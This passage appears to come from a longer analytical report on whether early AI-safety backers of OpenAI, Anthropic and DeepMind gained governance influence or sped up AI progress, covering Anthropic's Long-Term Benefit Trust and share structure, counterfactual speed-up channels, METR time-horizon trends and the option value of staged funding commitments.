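Tallinn's stake of about 1% could not have stopped Google from buying DeepMind. Google bought all the shares, which let it choose the directors.

DeepMind's founders then spent years trying to win back some independence. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that they had asked for a legal structure like those non-profits use, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year without agreeing. The founders failed even though they ran the laboratory and Google badly wanted to keep them, which gave them far more leverage than a small early investor ever had.

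Tallinn has known Hassabis since about 2011 and respects him. In a 2026 interview with the physicist and podcast host Steve Hsu, Tallinn guessed that much of Hassabis's effort goes into navigating Google's internal politics. If so, even a chief executive who shares a backer's worries may have limited freedom to act on them.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders tried to build something sturdier. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company, who choose a growing share of its directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust was to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. The board has since grown to seven, and the Trust elects four of them.

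The Trust reached its majority in 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to Anthropic's announcement. Jay Kreps, another of the Trust's directors, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that his seat was still empty in early October, so for those months the board had three directors from the Trust and three from the shareholders, even though the Trust had the right to a majority. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

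Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before it listed on the stock market in November, sets out five classes of share.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three directors |
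| T (a single share) | The Trust | Elects the other four directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

The Trust's share has no expiry date, but Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which make a hostile takeover slower.

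On paper this protects the company's mission very well from investors, but it is less clear that it does so from the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Before the filing, loops had found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation, and assumed that any way of dissolving the Trust must be in the Trust's founding agreement, which was not public.

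The Trust's members matter as much as its rules. The first five, in 2023, included Christiano. The four in late 2026 were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that a fifth member, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. This is not improper, but it is awkward for a body whose value lies in its independence.

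The Trust does have some useful rights. Anthropic has to warn it before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which gives its directors a chance to object. In October, both members of the board's safety and risk committee were directors the Trust had chosen. But when Stokel-Walker asked who would decide whether to release a dangerous model, the law scholar Kevin Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement that the board make that decision.

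When 80,000 Hours asked Karnofsky in 2025 whether such arrangements had failed, he said he was "less positive" about them than he had been. They had appealed to him around 2020 partly because so few other projects seemed reliably good, and partly because a company's governance is hard to undo once in place. He now put more weight on how they can go wrong in unexpected ways and cause a backlash. He described the Trust as an "ongoing experiment" that guarantees nothing, but he did not call such arrangements useless.

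His wife's stake in Anthropic gives him a reason to judge the company kindly, and he told listeners not to simply trust him. But his view shifted against that interest, which makes the shift more believable. The shift also matters for the chain, because he once liked that governance was hard to reverse, and that would make bad governance hard to reverse too.

### Tallinn's account of his own voice

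Tallinn has tried to influence labs as an investor for longer than almost anyone. By April 2023 he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups, and he told Semafor that "Plan A failed".

Tallinn was disappointed when Anthropic and the other labs he had funded did not sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Anthropic said it never signs petitions. Tallinn complained that the labs' leaders, who had listened to him, were concerned in private but publicly avoided any step that would address their concern.

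Whether a lab signs a letter is a narrow test of a backer's influence, though. Tallinn also told Semafor that Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, and that it had held back its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns. But he wasn't sure anyone should be building such systems. A backer who wants a careful lab could conclude from the same facts that the plan had worked.

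By 2026 Tallinn's influence had shrunk further. He told Hsu that as Anthropic's board had grown, each stakeholder had "less and less voice". Events had also sped up so much that they were hard to follow for anyone not in town, and he lives in Estonia. Luke Muehlhauser, the director he had argued for, was no longer on the board. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, so if his influence has shrunk this much in five years, smaller backers should expect to have even less.

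Hsu asked Tallinn whether he had played a part in Anthropic's decision to offer Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, only to selected organisations in April 2026. Tallinn said, "Not directly."

### Influence that leaves no trace

Tallinn's "not directly" leaves room for indirect influence, some of which would be almost impossible to see from outside. For example, a director can ask an awkward question early enough that a bad proposal never comes to a vote. The question wouldn't appear in the minutes, and the managers might sincerely remember the better plan as their own idea. So a lack of visible wins is only weak evidence that a supporter had no effect.

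The labs have also shown restraint. Tallinn called the Mythos decision the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies would not regulate themselves. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it fell short in alignment tests. Early supporters had hoped the labs would make costly decisions like these.

It is much harder to show that the supporters caused the delays. Christiano had joined OpenAI's safety committee less than three weeks before the Reuters report, and there is no public evidence that the committee made the decision. Both companies also had ordinary reasons to wait. A model that can break into computer systems exposes its maker to lawsuits and angry governments, and customers don't want a model that does things they didn't ask for. In Dai's terms, these were legible problems, which company leaders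 could easily see for themselves.

The community more plausibly influenced the labs through their employees. Safety-minded employees may have designed the tests that caught the problem or pushed their managers to take the results seriously, and some of them came to the labs through the community's conferences, courses and job advice. But nobody has traced either decision back to those programs.

A supporter can also have influence by choosing which founders to back. When Tallinn backed Anthropic, he did not have to persuade Dario Amodei to worry about AI, because Amodei already did. Backing people who share your concerns avoids the first few links of the chain, but it still depends on their keeping both their views and their control of the company. Anthropic's founders have secured the control. The gain comes from helping them run a lab at all, so it is only as large as the chance that they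 would not have found the money elsewhere.

### What shareholders usually achieve

Because there are so few labs to study, evidence from ordinary companies can help check the invented probabilities. In *Active Ownership* (2015), Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li studied a large investor's records of 2,152 engagements with 613 American public companies between 1999 and 2009. The investor was pressing them to improve their environmental, social and governance practices. An engagement counted as a success if the company met the investor's goal.

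About 18% of the engagements succeeded, typically after about a year and a half. In the year after the first contact, the companies' shares beat those of similar companies by an average of 2.3%. The figure was 7.1% for successful engagements and about zero for the rest. Companies were more likely to agree if they had a reputation to protect and the capacity to make the change. On environmental and social matters, engagements were also more likely to succeed when investors worked together.

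The 18% covers roughly the first three links of the chain, compared with 12% in the invented figures. If the last two links still have even odds each, the probability for the whole chain would be 0.18 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4.5% instead of 3%.

This figure may be too high for AI labs. The study could not show what the companies would have done without the pressure, and some of the successes would probably have happened anyway. The gains in share price also suggest that many of the requests were good for business, or at least not very costly. Asking a lab to delay its best model while competitors release theirs is a much bigger request. On the other hand, Karnofsky had a vote on OpenAI's board and planned to visit every week, which is far closer contact than most shareholders get. The figure is best used as a reason to doubt a starting estimate of 50%.

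Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, used a mathematical model to study whether investors who dislike what a company does should sell their shares or keep them and vote. They found that if most investors care even slightly about harm to others, voting leads to the best outcome for society. Selling does so only if everyone cares a great deal. If most investors are purely selfish, selling works better than voting, but generally neither achieves the best outcome.

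A made-up example shows how even slight concern for others can change a shareholder's vote. Suppose a safety measure would cost a company's shareholders $100 million and spare other people $300 million of harm. Someone who owns 0.001% of the company would lose $1,000. If she gives other people's money a thousandth of the weight of her own, the net benefit to everyone else, about $200 million, is worth $200,000 to her. So if her vote might decide the matter, she votes for the measure. If she sells instead, someone who cares less can buy her shares, and the only effect on the company is a slightly lower share price.

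This gives some theoretical support to Tallinn's idea of displacing investors who don't care about safety. But the result depends on shareholders having binding votes, and most early backers had few or none.

Anthropic's current shareholders have hardly any more influence. The company warned them in its filing that they generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote. Lichtenberg explains that the exception is when most of the seven founders cannot agree. The founders' share of the vote is then divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the ordinary shareholders decide.

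## Counting how much support speeds up AI

A backer with almost no say over a lab may still have helped it move faster. The influence discount reduces the safety gain but not the speed-up, so the speed-up needs its own estimate. Support can speed up AI through five channels: money, skilled people, endorsement, published techniques and added competition. For each channel, the estimate should count only the speed-up that would not have happened without the support.

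### Money

For money, replaceability gives a simple formula:

counterfactual money = amount × (1 − share others would have supplied)

Open Philanthropy's grant gave OpenAI $10 million a year. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, a quarter of its expenses, so its total spending was about $32 million. The grant covered nearly a third of that.

Converting dollars into days also requires assuming that OpenAI's progress was proportional to its spending, and that OpenAI supplied 5% of the field's progress towards advanced AI. The 5% is an invented figure. If other donors would have given only 20% of the grant, the remaining $8 million a year paid for a quarter of OpenAI's work, or about 1.3% of the field's. Over the three years of the grant, that equals about two weeks of the field's progress.

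| | Others would have supplied 90% | Others would have supplied 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual money per year | $1 million | $8 million |
| Share of OpenAI's 2017 spending | 3% | 25% |
| Speed-up over three years | Under 2 days | About 2 weeks |

Laing would not have traded a week for a 5% gain in OpenAI's focus on alignment, so his verdict could turn on replaceability alone.

The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI would have found the $10 million without Open Philanthropy. It had $1 billion in pledges, Musk's backing and some of the best-known researchers in the field, so it could probably have raised another $10 million. It could also have taken investors' money earlier than it did. But OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, far short of the pledges. It also said it realised in early 2017 that it would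 need billions of dollars a year, more than its leaders thought a non-profit could raise. Another donor who knew this might have seen little point in giving $10 million, but by the same reasoning, Open Philanthropy's $10 million did little to bring advanced AI closer.

The two-week figure is probably too high, because the grant covered a smaller share of OpenAI's spending each year as that spending grew. The figure would be far too low if OpenAI had needed the grant to survive, but there is no sign that it did.

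Before giving, a funder can test how replaceable its money is by asking other likely donors what they would do if it didn't give. Afterwards, it can check whether the lab had money left over at the end of the year, which would mean the lab was short of something other than money.

### Skilled people

Greenblatt thought that people had sped up AI far more than money had. In the comments under Remmelt's list, he guessed that staff who joined OpenAI out of effective altruist or longtermist concerns (roughly, a wish to do the most good, or to protect the far future) had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. He said his estimate was higher than those of others he had talked to. Laing was surprised that having these people at OpenAI, rather than others, could make so much difference.

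Laing's surprise is about replaceability. OpenAI would have filled the jobs anyway, so each hire adds only the difference between that person's work and the next candidate's. The gain to the whole field also depends on what each of them would do without the OpenAI job. If the next candidate works at Google and OpenAI hires someone else, that candidate stays at Google and keeps doing AI research. The field then gains a whole researcher if the person hired would otherwise have worked outside AI, and almost nothing if they would have gone to another lab.

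A formula that Greenblatt devised later gives a rough check on his estimate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to describe how research labour and computing power for experiments combine to produce better AI software:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Suppose the staff in question worked at OpenAI for the seven years up to 2023. For their absence to have put the field six months behind, it would have had to reduce progress over that period by 7%. With computing power held fixed, that means losing about 13% of the field's research labour. A three-year delay would mean losing about 64%.

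The measure of labour has to include quality, since a few researchers can matter more than hundreds of others. Several of the main researchers behind GPT-3, the 2020 model that showed how far scaling could go, later founded Anthropic. So 13% is conceivable, but 64% for one group within one company is very hard to believe. A small group could also have had a larger effect in a way the formula leaves out, because impressive results persuade investors to pay for more computing power.

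Karnofsky's estimate is much lower. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined everyone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous staying away from AI companies and capabilities work. He expected this to slow AI only slightly, because the remaining companies would "snap up all the investment and capital and a lot of the talent". Karnofsky works at an AI company, so he has an interest in this conclusion.

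Greenblatt estimated the effect of work people had already done at OpenAI, most of it when few companies were trying to build very large language models. Karnofsky instead asked what would happen if people left in 2025, when the field had many more skilled researchers and far more money to hire them. Both could be right if people became easier to replace as the field grew. In that case, the early recruits accounted for most of the speedup, and someone who takes a job at a frontier lab today adds less.

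OpenAI's loss of eleven people to Anthropic is a natural test of how much a lab depends on particular staff. OpenAI evidently coped, since it released ChatGPT about two years later, but nobody knows what it would have done if the eleven had stayed. The case is also weak evidence about the field as a whole, because they went on building AI elsewhere. A more direct method is to ask new employees what other offers they had, and to ask their managers about the runner-up for the job. A funder should also track people who leave safety-funded organisations for capabilities work, as the founders of the startup Mechanize did.

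### Endorsement

An endorsement requires no money and has its effect mainly by attracting people. Its effect is therefore the share of recruits it brings in multiplied by what those recruits add. If the OpenAI grant accounted for 5% of the effect of the safety-minded staff there, on Greenblatt's estimate it brought advanced AI forward by nine days to eight weeks. That is at least comparable to the effect of the money, even if the money would have been hard to replace.

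Tallinn and Remmelt Ellen, who had compiled the list of the community's support for the labs, later argued over how this applies to Anthropic. Tallinn said that without him and Moskovitz, the founders could have set up the company and raised the same amount just as easily, perhaps at a better valuation. He thought they chose investors like him to keep venture capitalists' interest in profit from shaping their early strategy. If so, replaceability was close to 100%, meaning Anthropic would have raised almost all of its $124 million series A from other investors.

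Ellen replied that Anthropic would have found it harder to start without the two men, and could have lost much of its support if the wider safety community had turned against it. He conceded that this would also have alienated the founders, and that the community would have lost its influence over them. After hearing more from Tallinn, he accepted that venture capitalists would probably have invested a few hundred million dollars anyway. He still thought that an investment can look like approval, and that it makes the investor less free to criticise the company later.

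Tallinn agreed that investing could signal approval. This had given him pause at the time, and he had discussed it with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI. He thought it plausible, though unclear, that pointing to "aligned" investors had helped Anthropic recruit its first employees. Wei Dai had turned down a chance to invest, partly to avoid signalling approval.

By the end they hardly disagreed about the money, and the open question was whether Tallinn's backing had helped Anthropic recruit. The signal his investment sent was much harder to replace than the money itself. A venture capital firm could have provided the same funds, but its investment would not have reassured a researcher who was afraid of AI and unsure whether to join. A funder could ask Anthropic's early employees whether they would have joined a company with ordinary investors. Their answers would be imperfect, since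 people tend to remember their reasons for a decision as better than they were.

If the money was replaceable, Tallinn's investment also changed who collects the profits. He described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He admitted that this works badly if advanced AI arrives before he can sell his shares.

### Published techniques

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of safety research that may have sped up AI. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Christiano helped develop the method at OpenAI from 2017 as a basic form of alignment that researchers could build on. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT.

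In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano defended this work in the essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF had so far mattered little to AI companies' income, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected it to matter more in time, but thought someone else would almost certainly have developed it by then. He also thought that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and the change would have been more abrupt once they noticed.

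Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, found the first claim baffling because he saw RLHF as nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano answered that the conversational format and easy public access had mattered much more. He thought training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect.

OpenAI's 2022 tests do not settle this. People preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. That is a large gain, but the small model had also learned from written examples, and the two men disagreed about which part of the training mattered.

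The argument is now almost four years old, and reinforcement learning has since become central to AI progress. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training. But Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3 had a capability score of 149, against 127 for GPT-4o, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

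Reasoning models learn largely from problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, rather than from people's ratings, so these gains do not show that RLHF sped up AI. Early work on human feedback may still have helped by giving labs the staff and tools to run reinforcement learning on language models. Someone could check this by asking the people who built the first reasoning models what they reused from that work.

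The date of discovery matters as much as the size of the gain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together, that is about a 44-fold gain in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a technique that makes training 10% more efficient is worth about eight weeks of progress. If somebody else would have found it a year later, the field is eight weeks ahead for that year and then loses its lead, apart from whatever it built in the meantime. The experiments were small and covered only pretraining, so eight weeks is only a rough estimate.

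Funders also need to know whether a piece of safety research is really capabilities research. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined each model's results on ordinary capability tests into a single score, then checked across many models how closely safety benchmarks tracked that score. Many benchmarks tracked it closely, including a popular test of truthfulness, so a lab could report progress on "safety" just by making its models more capable. Other benchmarks didn't follow this pattern. For example, more capable models did worse on a test of hazardous knowledge.

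A correlation like this does not prove that research on a benchmark speeds up AI, though developers can train towards a benchmark once it exists. It does suggest checking whether a safety technique raises a model's score without making the model more capable in general. The models in that study are old now, but progress in safety and progress in capabilities remain hard to separate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that the reinforcement learning stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be honest and harmless.

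Labs now guard their techniques closely. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy makes outside checks harder, but it also means that supporting a lab mainly speeds up that lab, whereas support for a lab that publishes its methods helps all its rivals too.

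### Added competition

A new lab can also make existing labs move faster. Laing had this in mind when he quoted the head of Microsoft, who said "the race is on" after ChatGPT was released.

Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether the other companies would slow down if Anthropic dropped out. Karnofsky expected them to be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. He thought AI would slow down, but mostly because fewer people would be working on capabilities. If he is right, much of the speedup that seems to come from competition comes from adding skilled people, and a funder who counts both effects in full counts that part twice.

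Karnofsky's argument fits companies that want to race regardless of what their rivals do, but it fits Google in 2022 less well. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT came out, but didn't offer one to the general public until afterwards. A company can be willing to build a technology but wait to release it until a competitor goes first.

The backers' responsibility for any added competition depends on whether, and how soon, others would have provided the money instead. If venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic at the same time, as Tallinn believes, then his investment added no competitor. If they would have taken six months longer, then his investment gave other AI labs an additional competitor for those six months.

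Six months of work at Anthropic may count for much more now than in 2021. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and including models from other labs lowers the figure to 1.4. Even the lower figures matter for this channel, because a company that can speed up its research with its own AI puts more pressure on its rivals.

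To measure that pressure, an investigator would need rivals' internal plans from before and after the new lab appeared. Public release dates are a poor substitute because they don't show when those rivals had originally planned to release.

### What a month is worth

A speed-up of a month is easier to judge as a change in what AI can do on a given date. METR measures this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Moving the whole trend forward by one month therefore multiplies the horizon on any date by

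2^(1 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 1.21

A month gained makes the horizon 21% longer. The best public models can now handle tasks of about 27 hours on METR's new tasks. An extra month of progress would raise that to nearly 33 hours. The two weeks gained in the OpenAI example make the horizon about 9% longer.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. A 10% error in the doubling time would put the gain from a month between 19% and 24%.

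The 21% figure is harder to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So the difficulty of a 21% gain depends on where on the scale it starts.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. He compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with horizons in data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's real-work horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If real-work horizons double half as fast as METR's, a month of progress lengthens them by 10% instead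 of 21%.

### Whether people now matter more than money

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of training and running models, has been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders had assumed. People and ideas therefore seem to matter more than money, but Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

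In the formula Tadepalli uses, doubling research labour alone speeds up software progress by 46%, and doubling computing power alone speeds it up by 37%. Labour has a slightly larger effect, but money can pay for both researchers and computing power. Patel and Han's results make the contributions of labour and money even harder to separate, since most of the gains they found came from better data, which depends partly on ingenuity and partly on what a company can buy.

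AI now supplies much of the labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra research labour it would take to double Anthropic's overall pace. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up the company's research this much.

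Tadepalli thinks this gives AI too much credit. If AI made researchers much more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. Accounting for that purchase lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. On this account, money still matters a great deal, but in amounts no donor can supply. A $10 million gift would be about 0.01% of what Anthropic raised on the stock market in November, whereas in 2017 it was nearly a third of OpenAI's annual spending.

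Donors' money can therefore make almost no difference to today's frontier labs. Donors' endorsements and the people they steer towards jobs there are more likely to make a difference, though probably a smaller one than in 2017. At a young organisation with a small budget, a donor's money can still matter as much as it once did at OpenAI.

### A record that funders could keep

Most of the facts needed for these estimates are easy to collect when a funder makes a grant and very hard to recover years later. A short written record would preserve them.

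| Channel | Before the grant | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Money | What other donors say they would give | Whether the lab had cash left over |
| People | How many hires the grant should cause | What those hires would have done instead |
| Endorsement | What the funder will say in public, including its doubts | How many applicants mention the funder |
| Techniques | What the lab plans to publish, and who else is close | When others reached the same result |
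| Competition | Rivals' known plans and budgets | Whether rivals changed them, and why |

For each row, the funder would write down a range in days and the evidence that would change it. The ranges for OpenAI might be 2 to 14 days for money and 9 to 55 days for endorsement. If something fits in two rows, such as recruits who came because of the endorsement, the funder should count it only once.

Publishing part of the record would also help. Ellen suggested that Tallinn publicly state his worries about a company before investing in it, so that engineers thinking of applying would know what to watch for. This would also weaken the endorsement, and the funder might lose some goodwill with the founders.

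Comparing the speed of AI progress before and after a grant does not show how much the grant sped it up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models. Any grant made just before that acceleration would seem to have caused it.

Better public data would help with the later checks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic has published its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators verify them. These numbers could show a funder that a lab had sped up or was putting more of its computing power into safety. They would not show what would have happened without the grant,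 so the funder needs its own record.

### Speed at a careful lab

Some people think a speed-up at a careful lab can be worthwhile. Karnofsky, for instance, believes it would be bad on balance if safety-minded people left the field, even though their departure would slow AI a little. A company at the frontier can do much more than one far behind to develop cheap safety measures for others to copy, try out policies that regulators might later require, and gather evidence about what advanced AI can do.

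The objection is a good reason to record a lab's position separately from the speed of the whole field. Suppose a careful lab is six months behind the leader, and a grant cuts the gap to three. The lab gets many of the benefits Karnofsky describes, but the frontier advances no faster unless the leader speeds up in response or the lab's methods spread. Once the careful lab is in front, any further speed-up also speeds up the frontier. Early support for Anthropic helped it catch up, but Anthropic is now one of the leaders.

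Anthropic has a part in discussions about slowing down because it is a leading lab. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well his company's models predict text after pretraining. He proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. A small safety organisation could have suggested the same limits, but it would have had no such data to publish and no frontier model to hold back.

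The limits would have gaps. Anthropic points out that labs could respond to a cap on pretraining by getting more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, or by using the time to find better training methods. The limits are also still proposals, whereas building the labs has already sped up AI.

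## Preferring commitments that can be undone

Early backers of AI labs can't undo whatever speed their support added to AI. People considering today's AI safety bets could prefer reversible commitments, meaning support that they can stop and whose effects largely end when they do. If they can't tell whether a project will do good or harm, they can start small, see how it goes, and drop it if it goes badly. This freedom has what economists call option value, the value of being able to decide later, when you know more.

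### Wilderness and factories

The idea comes partly from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a stretch of wilderness now or leave it alone until the benefits were clearer. Someone who leaves it alone can still build next year, but someone who builds can't bring the wilderness back. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model with two periods, in which the option value is

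E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve])

E stands for the average over possible futures. The first term is the value of choosing after finding out which option is better, and the second is the value of choosing now based on the averages. The difference is never negative, because a person who learns something can always ignore it.

Dixit and Pindyck (1995), in *The New Option View of Investment*, introduce a similar idea for companies. Fisher illustrates it with a firm that could build a factory this year or wait a year to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. The chance to invest resembles a call option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the firm should count the lost option as a cost. Economists have calculated that even with moderate uncertainty, many projects should go ahead only if they are worth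 at least twice their cost.

Fisher shows that Arrow and Fisher's model has the same mathematical form as Dixit and Pindyck's. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes what they measure. Arrow and Fisher's model measures the value of learning to someone who waits, while Dixit and Pindyck's measures the net value of waiting. The two values can differ when delay causes losses.

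The OECD lists three conditions for the environmental version: uncertainty, an irreversible step, and an opportunity to learn more. Funders of AI labs face plenty of uncertainty and irreversible steps, so the opportunity to learn more deserves most of their attention.

### A staged bet

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bet on a lab has a 55% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 45% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Committing everything at once has an expected value of 5.5 − 4.5 = 1 unit of good.

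Now suppose the funder commits a fifth, then gets a signal about the lab that is right 80% of the time. The funder commits the rest only if the signal is favorable.

| Part of the bet | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 2 | 0.2 |
| Rest, if the lab is good and the signal is right | 0.55 × 0.8 × 8 | 3.52 |
| Rest, if the lab is bad and the signal is wrong | −0.45 × 0.2 × 8 | −0.72 |
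| Total | | 3 |

Staging triples the value of the bet, even though the funder knows no more at the start than before. For other levels of accuracy, the table simplifies to

value = 0.2 + 8 × (accuracy − 0.45)

At 50% accuracy the signal is no better than a coin toss, and the staged bet is worth only 0.6. The funder would do better to commit everything at once, because acting on the signal means dropping good labs as often as bad ones. Staging breaks even at 55% accuracy. Below that, a lab with a bad signal is still more likely to be good than bad, so the funder should ignore the signal, and staging gains nothing.

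A funder might easily fall short of 55%. As in the earlier example of catastrophe risk, even a good final outcome would barely change the odds that supporting a lab had helped. A funder who asks only whether the lab seems to be a force for good could be close to tossing a coin. The funder will do better by asking about things people can check, such as whether a director changed a decision or whether safety staff stayed.

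### What a supporter can take back

The example also assumes that stopping cancels four-fifths of the good and four-fifths of the harm. Real support is rarely so tidy.

| Support | What the supporter can stop | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly grant | The next payment | What the lab built with the earlier ones |
| Shares | Owning them, by finding a buyer | The money, which the company keeps |
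| Public endorsement | Further praise | Recruits who joined because of it |
| Help in founding a lab | Further help | The lab |
| Training and job advice | The programme | The skills, and the jobs people took |
| Published methods | Further publication | The methods, which anyone can use |
| Added competition | Very little | Rivals' new plans and budgets |

An endorsement is partly reversible, because a backer who changes their mind can publish a criticism. But the criticism may not reach the people who heard the praise, and someone who moved to another city for a job won't necessarily quit because a donor has second thoughts.

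FTX's bankruptcy is a rare case of a major backer disappearing altogether. Anthropic kept the $500 million and carried on.

Stopping can even make things worse if it gives up the good and leaves the harm. Take the staged bet again, but suppose that once the first fifth has got the lab going, a bad lab does its full 10 units of harm whether or not the funder continues. A good lab still does 10 units of good if the funder stays and only 2 if it leaves. With an 80% accurate signal, the good averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 units, and the bet is worth

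0.55 × 8.4 − 0.45 × 10 = 0.12

That is much less than the 1 unit from committing at once. The funder loses value with every false alarm and gains nothing from the true ones. Backing a new lab may be like this if the main harm comes from adding a competitor and the main benefit comes from the backer's continued influence.

### The OpenAI grant as a staged commitment

On paper, Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI had several features of a staged bet. Open Philanthropy paid the money in yearly instalments and planned a deeper review before any renewal. It also published its questions in advance, which few funders do.

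The published plan did not make the second or third payment depend on a review, though. The questions also had no thresholds, so nobody could say beforehand which answer would end the partnership. One was whether OpenAI still seemed to be among the few leading AI research groups, a test a lab could pass by racing ahead.

The first stage was also very large. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* puts its 2017 grants on AI risk at about $40 million, so OpenAI received three-quarters of the total. Three grants for technical safety research totaled $6.5 million.

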